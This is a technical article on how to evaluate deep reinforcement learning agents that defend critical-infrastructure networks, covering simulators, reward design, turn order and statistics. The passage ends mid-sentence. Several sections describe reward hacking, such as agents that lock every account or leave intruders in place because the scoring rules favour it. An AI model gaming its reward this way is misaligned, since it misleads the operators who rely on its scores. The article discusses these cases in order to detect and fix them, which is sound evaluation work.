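# Evaluating deep reinforcement learning agents for security in critical infrastructure

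## What learned defenders are and what an evaluation must show

A learned defender is a software agent trained by deep reinforcement learning to choose responses to intrusions in a computer network. It learns by trial and error, using a neural network to store what worked. Researchers propose such agents for the networks behind power, water, transport and other essential services, where an intruder can cross several machines in minutes and human analysts may not keep up. Almost all the evidence that the agents work comes from simulators, which imitate a network with abstract states and rules and run no real machines.

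For example, such an agent might defend a small plant with two water tanks. Three computers (two operator screens and an engineering workstation) can send commands to the controllers that run the tanks. Traffic between the workstation and the office network has just jumped. An intruder may have broken in, or an engineer may be moving files. The agent can either wait or reset the workstation. A reset reboots the workstation, renews its credentials and removes any intruder, but it may also disrupt the plant for a while.

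*Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) models a plant like this and assigns a penalty to each outcome. Resetting a computer carries a penalty of 2. A computer that the intruder has broken into adds 1.5 per time step, rising to 3.5 once the intruder has worked out how it controls the tanks, and a corrupted tank adds 10 per step. If an intruder has just broken into the workstation and gets one stage further at each step, waiting for three steps brings penalties of 1.5, 3.5 and 13.5, a total of 18.5. An immediate reset brings only 3.5 (2 for the reset and 1.5 for the first step). If there is no intruder, waiting brings no penalty and resetting brings 2. The agent should therefore reset whenever the chance of an intruder is above about 12%. If only two steps are counted, the threshold rises to 57%, and if only one is counted, waiting is always better.

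### The decision in the terms of reinforcement learning

The horizon is the number of steps over which consequences count. The reset is an action, and the policy is the rule, here a neural network, that turns the agent's observations into actions. After each action the agent receives a reward, which is a single number; a cost is a negative reward. An episode is one run of the task from a starting state to a fixed end, and the return is the total reward collected in it. In training, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 usually shrinks later rewards, so the agent learns to maximise r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. With γ = 1 every step counts equally, as in the sums above. The choice of horizon and discount factor partly determines what the agent will do. For example, lowering γ to 0.5 moves the three-step threshold from 12% to 39%, because the corrupted tank lies two steps away.

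The agent in the example sees packet counts and never the intruder, a condition known as partial observability. The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, write as the tuple (S, A, P, R, Ω, O, γ):

- S is the set of states: the true condition of every computer and tank, including how far the intruder has got.
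- A is the set of actions. The tank defender has seven: do nothing, reset one of the three computers, reset one of the two tank processes, or reset everything.
- P gives the probability of moving from one state to another after a given action.
- R is the set of possible rewards.
- Ω is the set of possible observations, here packet counts.
- O gives the probability of each observation in a given state after a given action.
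- γ is the discount factor.

As Hicks and colleagues point out, the environment is everything except the defending agent, so the attacker's behavior has no separate symbol and is part of P, along with the behavior of ordinary users and the machines. Changing the attacker therefore changes the problem, even on the same network.

A defender that knew P and O could keep a belief b, meaning a probability for every state, and revise it by Bayes' rule after taking action a and observing o:

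b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum predicts where the system has probably moved, and the factor O then gives more weight to states that make the new observation likely. The tank model has only 7,500 states, but Le and Stadler still judged exact updating too slow, so they approximated the belief with 500 sampled states. A simpler design gives the policy network the last few observations and relies on it to infer what it can from them.

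Training searches for a policy with a high expected return, and the usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO runs the current policy, which at first acts more or less at random, through a batch of episodes. A second network, the critic, estimates the return to expect from each situation. PPO then adjusts the policy's weights so that actions that turned out better than the estimate become more probable in similar situations and those that turned out worse become less probable. Because one batch is a noisy sample, PPO also clips the update, so that once an action's probability has shifted by a set fraction (20% in Le and Stadler's runs), shifting it further in that direction gains nothing. It then repeats the process with a new batch collected under the updated policy. Le and Stadler's training runs had 500 such rounds of 100 episodes, each 100 steps long, for a total of five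 million steps. In the simulator the policies converged in about an hour. On the emulated version of the plant, where containers run real software and a step lasts 30 seconds, five million steps would take nearly five years. Learned defenders are trained in simulators because training elsewhere would take too long and because an untrained agent would damage a live network.

### Why a wrong response can interrupt a service

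Office computers, servers and the networks between them are information technology (IT). Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and controllers that monitor and run physical processes. A typical component is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors, follows stored instructions and adjusts the process, often with little human involvement.

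Engineers usually describe an industrial network in layers, using the Purdue model. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight other agencies, sets out the layers. Sensors and actuators are at level 0 and PLCs are at level 1. Level 2 holds the screens and control systems for a single process. Level 3 holds the systems that cover a whole site, such as the database of past measurements. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. The intruder in the tank example starts in the business network and works downwards.

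The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains why IT practices from the upper layers do harm in the lower, OT layers. Rebooting a machine, an ordinary remedy in IT, is usually unacceptable in OT because many processes run continuously and staff must often schedule outages days or weeks ahead. IT security programmes typically put confidentiality first, then integrity, then availability, whereas OT puts safety first, then availability, with confidentiality last. The guide states, "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable."

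A false alarm from a learned defender can itself be a hazard. If an agent misreads a signal and resets an operator's screen, staff may lose their view of the process while the machine restarts, even though there is no attacker. CISA's guidance lists autonomous defence among the uses of AI at levels 4 and 5, and it advises owners to limit AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop. The tank defender resets supervisory computers and the tank processes themselves, so it would act in the layers where the guidance urges restraint. One compromise is an agent that only proposes actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Palmer, Parry and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of the decision problem in which the agent offers a short list of actions and a person picks one or ignores them all.

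### The simulators behind most results

*FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) counts Yawning Titan and CybORG among the dominant simulators. Yawning Titan, the more abstract of the two, reduces a network to a graph in which nodes represent machines and an attacker spreads along the links. CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym, models hosts, services and the stages of an attack, and is the basis for the CAGE Challenges, a series of public competitions.

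CAGE 2 is one of the most studied of these. Its network supports a factory and has 13 hosts in three subnets. The user subnet has five machines, the enterprise subnet has three servers and the defender's own host, and the operational subnet has three hosts and a critical server. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) sets out the rules. The attacker begins each episode with full control of one user machine and tries to reach the critical server. At each step, the defender picks one of 145 actions. It can scan the network, examine a host, plant a decoy service, remove an intruder who lacks full control of a host, or restore a host, which removes even an intruder with full control. Two scripts attack the network. B-line is given the network layout and takes the shortest route to the critical server, while Meander starts without the layout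 and works through each subnet in turn. A third script does nothing, to test whether the defender can leave the network alone when there is no attack activity.

At every step, the CAGE 2 defender loses 0.1 for each ordinary host and 1 for each server under the attacker's full control (not counting the permanent foothold), 1 for using Restore, and 10 if the attacker disrupts the critical server. A perfect return is zero. Against B-line over 100 steps, one competition entry that combined several PPO policies lost between 11.0 and 11.8 points on average, little more than the penalty for a single disruption. Ten needless restorations also carry the same penalty as one disruption. That may be reasonable for an office, but a plant that needs weeks of notice for an outage would need different weights. Testing in CAGE 2 would not reveal this difference, because its operational machines are ordinary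 Linux hosts with no PLC or physical process behind them.

MiniCAGE is a lightweight rewrite of the same task. In *CybORG++*, Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) measured it at 15 to 950 times the speed of the original, depending on how many runs went in parallel. They compared the two versions using six pairings of scripted defenders and attackers, with 500 episodes per pairing, and the returns matched almost perfectly. This is good evidence that the rules agree in the situations those scripts reach. A trained policy may reach other situations, and MiniCAGE does differ from the original in places. For example, it merges the various decoys into one action per host.

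CAGE 4 replaces the single defender with a team of agents and lengthens the episode to 500 steps. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) describes a reward that penalizes the team when simulated users lose work or cannot reach services, and when the attacker completes a disruption, though the paper's audit finds that a score also contains other things. A restoration occupies an agent for five steps and a removal for three, whereas each takes one step in CAGE 2. These longer actions are closer to real incident response and make poor timing more harmful.

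### Where use stands

Security teams already routinely use playbooks, fixed rules that isolate or reimage a machine without human involvement when a known signature appears. But Rice and colleagues, writing in November 2026, know of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning, and they note that surveys of the field place learned response at the research stage.

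Other work from 2026 fits that account. Du and Kiekintveld, also in November, train a defender in what they call an operational network, a term they define to exclude any production network with real attackers and real users. Their network is a cloud testbed with eight hosts, two scripted attackers and software that imitates staff. Le and Stadler list a trial on an industrial testbed, with an industrial partner, as future work. An operator could be running a learned defender privately, since few companies advertise how they protect themselves, but outsiders would have no evidence to judge it by.

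### The claims an evaluation may support

A buyer or regulator therefore has only tests to go on, and these vary in quality. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to security problems of all kinds and found at least two methodological pitfalls in every paper, with an average of 5.8. Much of the trouble comes from treating a modest result as evidence for a stronger claim. It helps to distinguish five claims, listed here from least to most ambitious. A later claim does not always depend on the earlier ones, since an agent could work well on real software for reasons nobody understands.

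1. The agent scores well in one simulator. The evidence is an average return over many episodes, against named attackers and beside sensible alternatives such as a hand-written rule. The claim covers the simulator with all its faults. Emerson and colleagues found that the original CAGE 2 code reliably penalised only some types of successful exploit, so a good score there could partly reflect break-ins that went uncharged.

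2. It scores well for understandable reasons. A policy can earn a high return by exploiting a quirk of the simulator, and Hicks and colleagues warn that such agents may then behave badly and unpredictably in the real world. B-line always heads for the same server by the shortest route, so a defender might simply learn where to stand. Supporting this claim means finding out which observations drive the agent's choices and whether a security engineer would accept them as grounds for acting.

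3. It holds on new networks and against new attackers. Real networks gain and lose machines, and intruders do not follow the training script. The evidence has to come from layouts and attack strategies that were absent from training. Le and Stadler say outright that their model is valid for one use case, one configuration and the attack types they studied, and many papers could say the same.

4. It works on real software. Here logins take time, commands half succeed, services depend on one another, and legitimate traffic looks like an attack. Simulators leave out much of this. An emulated network of virtual machines or containers puts some of it back, and industrial equipment puts back more.

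5. It is safe to connect to a plant. An average return cannot establish this, because a policy with an excellent average may still, once in a thousand episodes, shut down a process that was running normally. The claim needs limits on what the agent can do, evidence about its worst behaviour as well as its typical behaviour, and a way for operators to take over. Le and Stadler, whose defender is designed for OT, state that their work does not yet consider operational safety.

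## Defining the defence task and checking the simulator

Even the least ambitious of the five claims, that an agent scores well in one simulator, means little if the simulator represents the wrong problem. Hicks and colleagues, whose paper grew out of a November 2025 workshop with 25 specialists, divide the difference between a simulator and a real network into two parts. The virtualisation gap concerns the network and its hosts, users and attackers, and more realistic software can narrow it. The modelling gap concerns how observations, actions, rewards and time steps represent the defence problem. Even a perfect replica of a plant would not close the modelling gap, because the agent could still receive the wrong information or earn reward for the wrong outcome.

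### Writing the task down

Hicks and colleagues recommend describing the real problem before choosing software. The description should cover the network's layout, the services that must stay available, the assets to protect, the attacker's assumed goals and methods, and the defender's powers and limits. It should also define success and list what is still unknown, such as how often the malware detector is wrong. They then recommend building a "minimum viable problem", a small version that keeps the central decision and its main causes. The plant with two water tanks is about the right size.

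The description must then become a fully specified POMDP. The specification of MiniCAGE by McFadden and colleagues shows the level of detail needed. The agent observes 78 numbers, six for each of the 13 hosts: two for recent attacker activity, two for the attacker's level of access, one for scans and one for the decoys still available. It has 53 possible actions. It can wait, or it can choose one host and analyse it, clean it, restore it or plant a decoy on it. The transition rules include a 5% chance that an exploit does not show up in the next observation.

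Reward weights need exact values too. In the tank example, raising the penalty for a reset from 2 to 10 would move the threshold for resetting from about 12% to 59%. Readers can't tell these two cases apart if a paper mentions only "a penalty for resets".

Published work often leaves such gaps. For their review, McFadden and colleagues collected 1,603 papers and narrowed them, by venue, citations and topic, to 66 published between 2018 and 2025. Two reviewers independently judged every paper against 11 pitfalls, marking each pitfall as present, partly present or absent. They agreed on 81.5% of the judgements and settled the rest by discussion, choosing the milder verdict where the evidence was ambiguous. The average of 5.8 pitfalls per paper includes partial cases. Full cases alone average about three. Five of the pitfalls concern the task and the simulator:

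| Pitfall | Papers with the full problem | Papers with part of it | Reviewers' initial agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete specification | 4 | 35 | 75.8% |
| Incorrect model of the task | 17 | 6 | 89.4% |
| Partial observability ignored | 20 | 20 | 72.7% |
| Oversimplified environment | 12 | 15 | 80.3% |
| Assumptions that deployment cannot meet | 10 | 9 | 80.3% |

The state space was unclear in 22 papers, the transitions in 18, the actions in 14 and the rewards in 10. These counts are only a rough guide to network defence, because just seven of the 66 papers are about it, the review excluded teams of agents, and the reviewers agreed least often on partial observability, the most common of the five problems.

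An experiment in the same paper shows how an oversimplified environment misleads. Its agents look for SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker slip commands into a website's database queries. One agent trained only on sites that do not filter their input, and another trained on a mixture of filtered and unfiltered sites. They looked equally good on unfiltered test sites, where the first found 88.7% of the flaws and the second 88.5%, but on filtered sites the first found 29.8% and the second 41.1%.

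### What the agent may see

Every number in the observation should come from something that the site's monitoring tools, logs or alerts would produce, with realistic delays and errors. Workshop participants used the term "magic" observations for information that only a simulator could supply, such as a flag that marks a host as compromised. These flags are easy to add by accident because the simulator already stores each host's true status. They also appear in good research. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) includes the compromise status of every node in the observation for its Yawning Titan experiments. The results of those experiments are informative about rewards, but much less so about coping with missed alerts.

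An observation can also contain too little information. Emerson and colleagues found that the original CAGE 2 code sometimes left an exploit out of the defender's observation, which made detection much less likely on certain hosts. Designers can also lose information by merging features. McFadden and colleagues separated some merged features in the observation of an agent that looks for script-injection flaws in websites, which lengthened the observation from 47 numbers to 53. The share of flaws the agent found rose from 75.2% to 85.3% over 20 runs, but the confidence intervals overlap widely, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

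A simple check is to list each observation in a table with its source, delay, rates of missed and false alerts, and the value the agent receives if the sensor fails. Measured traffic is the best basis for the error rates. Observations without a source should be removed, and any information that a human analyst would consult should be added if the agent can have access to it. In the tank plant, a maintenance calendar might help the agent distinguish an engineer moving files from an intruder. The observation should also include the agent's own status. Rice and colleagues report that the CAGE 4 simulator silently discards actions sent to a busy agent, and that the documented observation omits the busy flag.

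The policy also needs some memory of past observations. It can take the last few observations as input or use a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step. Of the 40 papers that McFadden and colleagues marked down for partial observability, eight acknowledged the problem but did not address it.

### Testing the actions

Each action should match an operation that staff could carry out with the privileges the agent will have. The tester should run every action on every host, both when it should work and when it should fail, and check the simulator's internal state afterwards. This would catch faults like those Emerson and colleagues found in CAGE 2. The code treated a decoy for one service as a decoy for another, one type of decoy could not be removed, and exploits failed on some hosts where they should have worked. A defender trained on that code could learn to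 neglect a host that is safe only because of a bug.

Hicks and colleagues also recommend masking, or removing impossible actions from the agent's choices at each step. Without it, the agent spends training time on actions that do nothing. They add that if real monitoring would reveal an action's effects, those effects should appear in the agent's later observations, because otherwise it has little to learn from.

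These tests show that the code follows its rules. To check whether the rules are right, Hicks and colleagues recommend comparing observations, actions and transitions with real software, even if training will use a very abstract simulator. They cite NASimEmu, which connects a simulator and an emulator through a shared interface so that developers can compare the two. They are wary of purpose-built simulators that are only moderately realistic, which can add complexity and still get the dynamics wrong.

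### Whether a high reward means a good defence

Reward hacking occurs when an agent finds an effective but unintended way to earn reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two overlapping kinds. In the first, the reward is flawed, and the agent scores well without doing the intended task. In the second, the reward is reasonable, but the environment has a bug or lacks a constraint. The fix is to change the scoring rules in the first case and repair the simulator in the second.

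McFadden and colleagues give the example of a defender that locks every account, which shuts out legitimate users as well as intruders. Including simulated users guards against this if the reward penalises their lost work. In a simulator without users, cutting off the whole network may carry no penalty.

Other flaws are harder to spot. Bates and colleagues point out that CAGE 2 gives the same penalty, 0.1 per step, for a compromised operational host as for a compromised user host, although the operational host is closer to the critical server. Each use of Restore carries a penalty of 1. With nine steps left in an episode, ignoring a compromised user host adds a penalty of only 0.9, so the agent scores better by leaving the intruder in place unless the attacker moves on to another host. Yet the attacker has to pass through user hosts to reach anything important. In MiniCAGE, agents trained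 on this reward restored enterprise hosts 57 times per 100-step episode and user hosts only 16 times.

A tester can check a reward before training by writing several short incident histories, such as a false alarm, a slow intrusion and a break-in that the defender clears too late. Plant engineers rank the histories from best to worst, and the tester ranks them by calculated return. If the two rankings differ, the weights are wrong or the engineers have a concern that the reward leaves out.

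Outcomes also need to be counted separately, because an agent's return measures only how well it optimised its reward. *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) counts the attacker's successful disruptions in a simulator with CAGE 2's main penalties. The average was 964 for a scripted defender that only monitors, 99 for one trained with PPO, and 2 for a trained defender that combined preventive measures with fast response. A plant manager can interpret these figures without knowing the reward. Counting the agent's actions also helps, because it shows whether changing the reward changed the tactics as intended. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) compares the actions of a baseline defender and two "proactive" ones, trained under different rewards, against ordinary, stealthy and aggressive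 attackers.

### Timing and turn order

On a real network, attackers, users and defenders all act at once. Most simulators make them take turns, and the choice of who goes first can matter a great deal. McFadden and colleagues trained PPO defenders in MiniCAGE under three turn orders and tested each defender under all three. The average returns were:

| Order in training | Tested with attacker first | Tested with defender first | Tested with random order |
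|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker first | −15.8 | −21.0 | −18.3 |
| Defender first | −72.7 | −17.2 | −45.5 |
| Random order | −28.4 | −19.9 | −24.6 |

A defender trained to move first scores −17.2 in that order and −72.7 when the attacker moves first. The extra loss of 55.5 points is equivalent to more than five disruptions of the critical server, and nothing about the network or the attacker's script has changed. (Swapping the attacker's script, which the paper also tried, did comparable damage.)

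The paper offers little explanation for why the loss is so lopsided, but MiniCAGE's rules suggest one. Both sides choose their moves based on the state at the start of the step. Suppose the attacker has just gained limited access to a host. A defender that moves first can use Remove, which works as long as the attacker lacks full control. If the attacker moves first, it can take full control before Remove runs, so Remove fails. A defender trained to move second therefore has to rely on stronger or earlier measures, such as restoring the host or planting decoys in advance, and these still work if it later moves first.

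In Bates and colleagues' Yawning Titan experiments, tactics also changed with turn order. Under one of their rewards, agents that moved first placed a decoy in 99% of steps, while agents that moved second restored a node in every step. A policy trained to move first therefore has had little practice at restoring nodes.

A simulator's documentation may not make clear whether the attacker or the defender acts first. McFadden and colleagues treat defender-first as MiniCAGE's original order in their experiment, but their specification puts the attacker first. Bates and colleagues call attacker-first standard in both CAGE 2 and Yawning Titan. Logging a few steps to check the order is safer than relying on the documentation.

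Bates and colleagues recommend evaluating with a random turn order by default. In their version, the attacker sometimes acts twice before the defender can respond, and the scores got much worse under every reward they tried. Random order may not be best for training, though. In the MiniCAGE results, training with the attacker first beat training with random order in two of the three tests and roughly tied in the third.

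A related problem is that the standard formulation treats every step as the same amount of time, and both the discount factor and the episode length depend on that assumption. In the emulated tank plant, where each step lasts 30 seconds, a four-minute reset should take eight steps, and the attacker should be able to keep moving during them. Hicks and colleagues advise representing durations, delays and overlapping actions explicitly. If a simulator must keep using turns, they advise measuring how sensitive the policy is to their order.

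### Counting compromises within a step

Most simulators calculate the observation and the reward only at the end of a step. If the attacker takes over a machine and the defender restores it within the same step, neither will record the intrusion. Bates and colleagues therefore propose a ground-truth score:

Score(t) = max(m_intra, m_end)

Here m_intra is the number of compromised nodes partway through step t, and m_end is the number at the end of the step. A lower score is better. If two nodes are already compromised, the attacker compromises another, and the defender then restores one, m_intra is 3 and m_end is 2, so the score is max(3, 2) = 3.

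In the Yawning Titan experiments, the attacker strikes in 90% of steps and never fails. If it moves first, the best a defender can do is restore the node immediately, for an average ground-truth score of 0.9. Agents that earned a point for every step ending with a clean network achieved that score. They also got a perfect return of 100, because the reward did not count intrusions that were repaired within the same step, although these occurred in nine steps out of ten.

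The score requires the simulator's internal records, so nobody could calculate it on a live network. It is a tool for training and evaluation.

### Sparse and dense rewards

The ground-truth score allows a fair comparison between rewards because it does not depend on the reward used in training. A dense reward gives the agent feedback at most steps, usually by adding up many penalties, while a sparse reward does so only in a few specified situations. Bates and colleagues tested five rewards in Yawning Titan, on simple chains of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 nodes, with three turn orders. They trained 25 agents for each combination and ran each finished policy for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. They also tested four of the rewards in MiniCAGE against the B-line attacker. The table gives average ground-truth scores for agents trained with PPO. The Yawning Titan column covers all network sizes and turn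 orders, with decoys available.

| Reward | Signal in Yawning Titan | Yawning Titan score | MiniCAGE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no node is compromised | 2.69 | 1.29 |
| Sparse positive-negative | +1 if none is compromised, −1 if all are | 2.00 | 1.35 |
| Sparse negative | −1 if all nodes are compromised | 10.29 | 2.77 |
| Dense negative | −1 per compromised node | 6.29 | not tested |
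| Complex dense | −1 per compromised node, plus penalties for actions | 6.21 | 1.41 |

In MiniCAGE, the complex dense reward is the standard CAGE 2 reward, and the sparse negative signal is a penalty for disruption of the critical server.

In Yawning Titan, the two sparse rewards with a positive signal performed best. With 50 nodes and the attacker moving first, all 25 agents trained on each of these rewards reached the best possible score, and no agent trained on a dense reward did. The task was much harder when the order of moves was random. The best agent trained on the sparse positive reward then averaged 0.94 compromised nodes, but the mean across all 25 was about 27.

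Sparse rewards did best when the signal matched the defender's goal, the agent met it often during training, and each episode began in or near the goal state, with a clean network. The sparse negative reward failed the second condition, because a defender sees a fully compromised network less often as it improves and so has less to learn from. The success did not come from the reward being positive. On a 10-node network, subtracting 1 from the sparse positive reward made little difference in most settings, and a positive version of the dense reward did about as badly as the negative one. Bates and colleagues do not claim that sparse rewards are always better. These results may not hold for an operator who wants an agent to take over during an intrusion, because the agent would start far from the goal state.

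The evidence from MiniCAGE is weaker, and for critical infrastructure it arguably supports the opposite conclusion. The averages of 1.29 and 1.41 are close, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. The attacker disrupted the critical server 0.28 times per episode against agents trained on the sparse positive reward, 2.56 times against those trained on the positive-negative reward, and 0.03 times against those trained on the standard reward. The ground-truth score doesn't reflect this difference because it counts a user's PC and the critical server equally. Bates and colleagues suggest that more tuning might solve the problem, or that protecting the server above all else may mean sacrificing enterprise hosts. They consider that sacrifice untenable in practice, but the operator of an essential service might accept it.

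The score also does not count interruptions caused by the defender. Bates and colleagues note that sparse rewards led to fewer restorations in MiniCAGE, but agents trained with the sparse positive reward still averaged 66 restorations in 100 steps, compared with 86 under the standard reward. In Yawning Titan, the agents with the perfect return restored a node at every step. A plant that schedules outages weeks ahead would not accept restorations this frequent.

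Hicks and colleagues recommend sparse, goal-aligned rewards where feasible. Bates and Hicks co-wrote both papers, so their recommendation adds little independent support. For a plant, a sparse reward is worth trying alongside a dense one, provided that a step counts as good only if the process is working and the network is clean.

### Checklist before training

The list below combines the guidelines of Hicks and colleagues with checks based on the experiments above. The advice to document every assumption comes from their 2026 poster.

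1. Describe the network, the services that must keep running, the attacker and the agent's privileges. Agree with the plant's engineers on what counts as success.
2. List every assumption and unknown, with a plausible range for each.
3. Write down all states, observations, actions, transition rules and reward weights, along with the discount factor, episode length and turn order. Ask someone who has not seen the code to work out a few steps by hand, and compare the results with the simulator's.
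4. Give a source, a delay and error rates for each observation. Delete anything that only the simulator could know.
5. Run every action on every host, including cases where it should fail. Record whether the simulator carries it out, rejects it or drops it without an error.
6. Run scripted attackers and defenders whose results are easy to predict. With no attacker and a defender that only waits, the security penalties should be zero.
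7. Replay a sample of attacks and responses on real or emulated software, and compare the observations and outcomes with the simulator's.
8. Compare the engineers' ranking of incident histories with the ranking by return.
9. Try to cheat. Write scripts that lock every account, isolate every host or restore something at every step. If any of them scores well, fix the reward or the simulator.
10. Choose outcome measures that do not depend on the reward: compromises within and at the end of each step, disruptions of the physical process, and outages caused by the defender.
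11. Give actions realistic durations. Plan to test with the attacker first, the defender first and a random order.
12. Record the exact version of the simulator and the reward, and repeat the affected checks after any change.

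## Scoring a defender so that results can be compared

Running the same defender twice on the same simulator can give two different scores. In their audit of CAGE 4, Rice and colleagues repeated one short evaluation command and got average returns of −196.5 and −181. The command set a seed, the number that starts a random-number generator, so that the simulator would repeat the same random events. But the defender also picks its actions at random from a set of probabilities, and the command did not seed those choices.

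The audit covers KEEP, a PPO-trained policy that reads the network as a graph, and H-MARL Expert, a hierarchy in which one policy directs several specialised ones. Later papers use them as reference points because they are the only CAGE 4 defenders whose developers released both code and trained weights. Neither is the best defender, and KEEP came fifth of 14 in the competition, but the teams behind the four entries above it released nothing.

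Both published scores fall within the 95% confidence intervals from four repeats of 100 episodes. KEEP averaged −191.34 (−202.61 to −180.07), against a published −193.68, and H-MARL Expert averaged −131.34 (−140.61 to −122.08), against a published −129.53. A team that does nothing scores −6,592.68. The audit's criticisms are about what the scores include and how small a difference can be detected from them.

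### Three sources of variation

Some of the variation in returns comes from the scenario, meaning the network layout and other random conditions an episode starts with. Some comes from randomness in the policy's choice of actions. The rest comes from training, because a neural network that starts from different random weights and is trained on different episodes becomes a different policy.

Rice and colleagues ran KEEP on the same 100 scenarios with four policy seeds to separate the effect of the scenario from that of the policy's choices. The standard deviation of the return was 59.39 points within a scenario and 21.03 between scenarios. Variances add, so the policy's share of the total variance is 59.39² / (59.39² + 21.03²), or 88.9%. The interval around that figure is wide (71.6% to 99.8%), and the share falls to 72.0% without the five most variable scenarios. The policy's share also includes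 more than the choice of actions, since one different action early in an episode changes what the attacker and the simulated users do afterwards.

They then retrained KEEP from scratch with three training seeds. After 2,000 updates, when improvement stops according to a comment in KEEP's code, the three policies averaged −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97. Only one matched the released policy. The averages span 126.7 points, more than five times the width of the released policy's confidence interval. Two of the three policies were still improving when training ended, so part of the spread may come from differences in how quickly they learned.

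| Source of variation | Standard deviation in CAGE 4 | How to measure it | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 21 points | Run the policy on many environment seeds | The seeds and the number of distinct scenarios |
| Policy's random choices | 59 points | Repeat each scenario with several policy seeds | The seeds, and whether the policy samples its actions or always takes the most probable one |
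| Training run | About 66 points, from only three runs | Retrain from scratch with several training seeds | Every run's average, the training length, and how the developers chose which policy to keep |

The method of choosing actions and the number of distinct scenarios are easy to overlook. KEEP scores −187.32 on the 100 scenarios when it samples its actions and −552.22 when it always takes the most probable one. The second version is a much worse defender, though an operator might prefer it because it is more predictable. The number of distinct scenarios can be smaller than the number of episodes. KEEP's script for parallel evaluation assigns each worker one scenario and reuses it, so a 100-episode run with 12 workers covers at most 12 scenarios.

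The confidence interval has to match the claim. For a claim about one trained policy, the tester can average the episodes for each policy seed and build the interval from those averages. KEEP's four averages have a standard error of 3.54. With four values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 3.18 instead of the usual 1.96, so the interval extends about 11 points either side of the mean.

A claim about a training method needs an interval calculated across training runs, which more episodes from one policy can't provide. Bates and colleagues could calculate one because they had 25 runs per setting, but their experiments took about 1,478 processor days, which helps explain why few papers do the same. They also report the interquartile range across runs, the width of the middle half of the scores, after standardising the scores to make different rewards comparable. Standardising can hide how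 many points separated the runs, so the raw range is worth reporting too.

### Pairing and sample size

Comparing two defenders on the same environment seeds removes some of the noise. The tester subtracts one return from the other in each episode, then calculates the average difference and its confidence interval. Bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the list of differences, gives an interval without assuming that the differences follow a bell curve. The number of episodes each defender won is also useful, because a few very large wins can give a defender the higher average even if it lost most episodes.

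Even so, a comparison over 100 paired episodes can be misleading. When Rice and colleagues compared KEEP with itself under different policy seeds, the averages differed by up to 14.9 points. In one pairing, the better run won 66 of the 100 episodes, which would be statistically significant on a simple test even though both runs used the same defender.

The top two entries on the CAGE 4 leaderboard are 4.65 points apart (−113.81 and −118.46). The standard error of KEEP's average over 100 episodes is about 6.3, which implies a standard deviation of 6.3 × √100 = 63 for single episodes. Suppose a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 4.65 points, and accepts a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none. The number of episodes for each agent is

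n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 63² / 4.65² ≈ 2,900

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The formula assumes independent episodes, a standard deviation of 63 for both agents, and averages that are roughly normally distributed. The leaderboard page lists no spread for any entry, so 63 is a guess taken from KEEP. With a standard deviation of 50, close to H-MARL Expert's, the answer would be about 1,800.

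Pairing might not help much here. If it removed only the scenario's share of the variance, the tester would still need about 2,560 pairs. The comparisons of KEEP with itself give a more direct estimate. The standard deviation of the paired differences ranged from 62.1 to 101.1 points, which implies that the tester would need 1,400 to 3,700 pairs. Pairing would save more on a benchmark whose scenarios differ more in difficulty.

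Large gaps are much easier to establish. About 25 episodes each would usually reveal the 50.89-point gap between KEEP and H-MARL Expert on the paired scenarios. By the same formula, if retraining really produces a standard deviation of 66 points, showing that one training method beats another by 50 points takes about 28 training runs of each. The 66-point estimate is very rough because it comes from three runs, but it suggests that comparing one trained policy per method gives little evidence about which method is better.

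### The worst episodes

An average can hide rare disasters. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean of the worst cases. For a chosen fraction α, such as the worst 5% of episodes, Bates and colleagues define it as

CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α(X)]

where X is the return and VaR_α, the value at risk, is the return that marks off the worst fraction α.

The invented sample below has ten episodes for each of two defenders. With α at 20%, CVaR is the mean of the worst two.

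| Defender | Returns | Mean | CVaR at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −8, −9, −9, −10, −10, −10, −11, −11, −12, −110 | −20 | −61 |
| B | −22, −23, −24, −24, −25, −25, −26, −26, −27, −28 | −25 | −27.5 |

Defender A has the better mean and wins nine of the ten episodes, but Defender B has a much better CVaR. If −110 represents a long outage at a water plant, most operators would choose B.

Testers should fix α before they see any results and calculate CVaR from single episodes, since averaging episodes first would hide the worst ones. They also need many episodes, because the worst 5% of 100 is only five, and a few unusual scenarios can decide the result. In CAGE 4, KEEP's return on its most variable scenario had a standard deviation of 335.4 points across policy seeds, compared with 36.5 on the median scenario. CVaR also doesn't account for failures too rare to appear in the sample, so testers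 need a statistical bound for those.

### Dropped actions and an unlisted charge

Running more episodes makes a score more precise but does not reveal which rewards and penalties it includes. The audit found that the CAGE 4 simulator deducts one point from the team's score for every Restore action, even those it drops because the agent is busy. The code describes this deduction as a penalty for the host's downtime, which is reasonable, but the reward tables in the challenge's documentation do not list it.

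KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid wasted charges because their developers wrote code that checks whether an agent is busy. Rice and colleagues switched those checks off:

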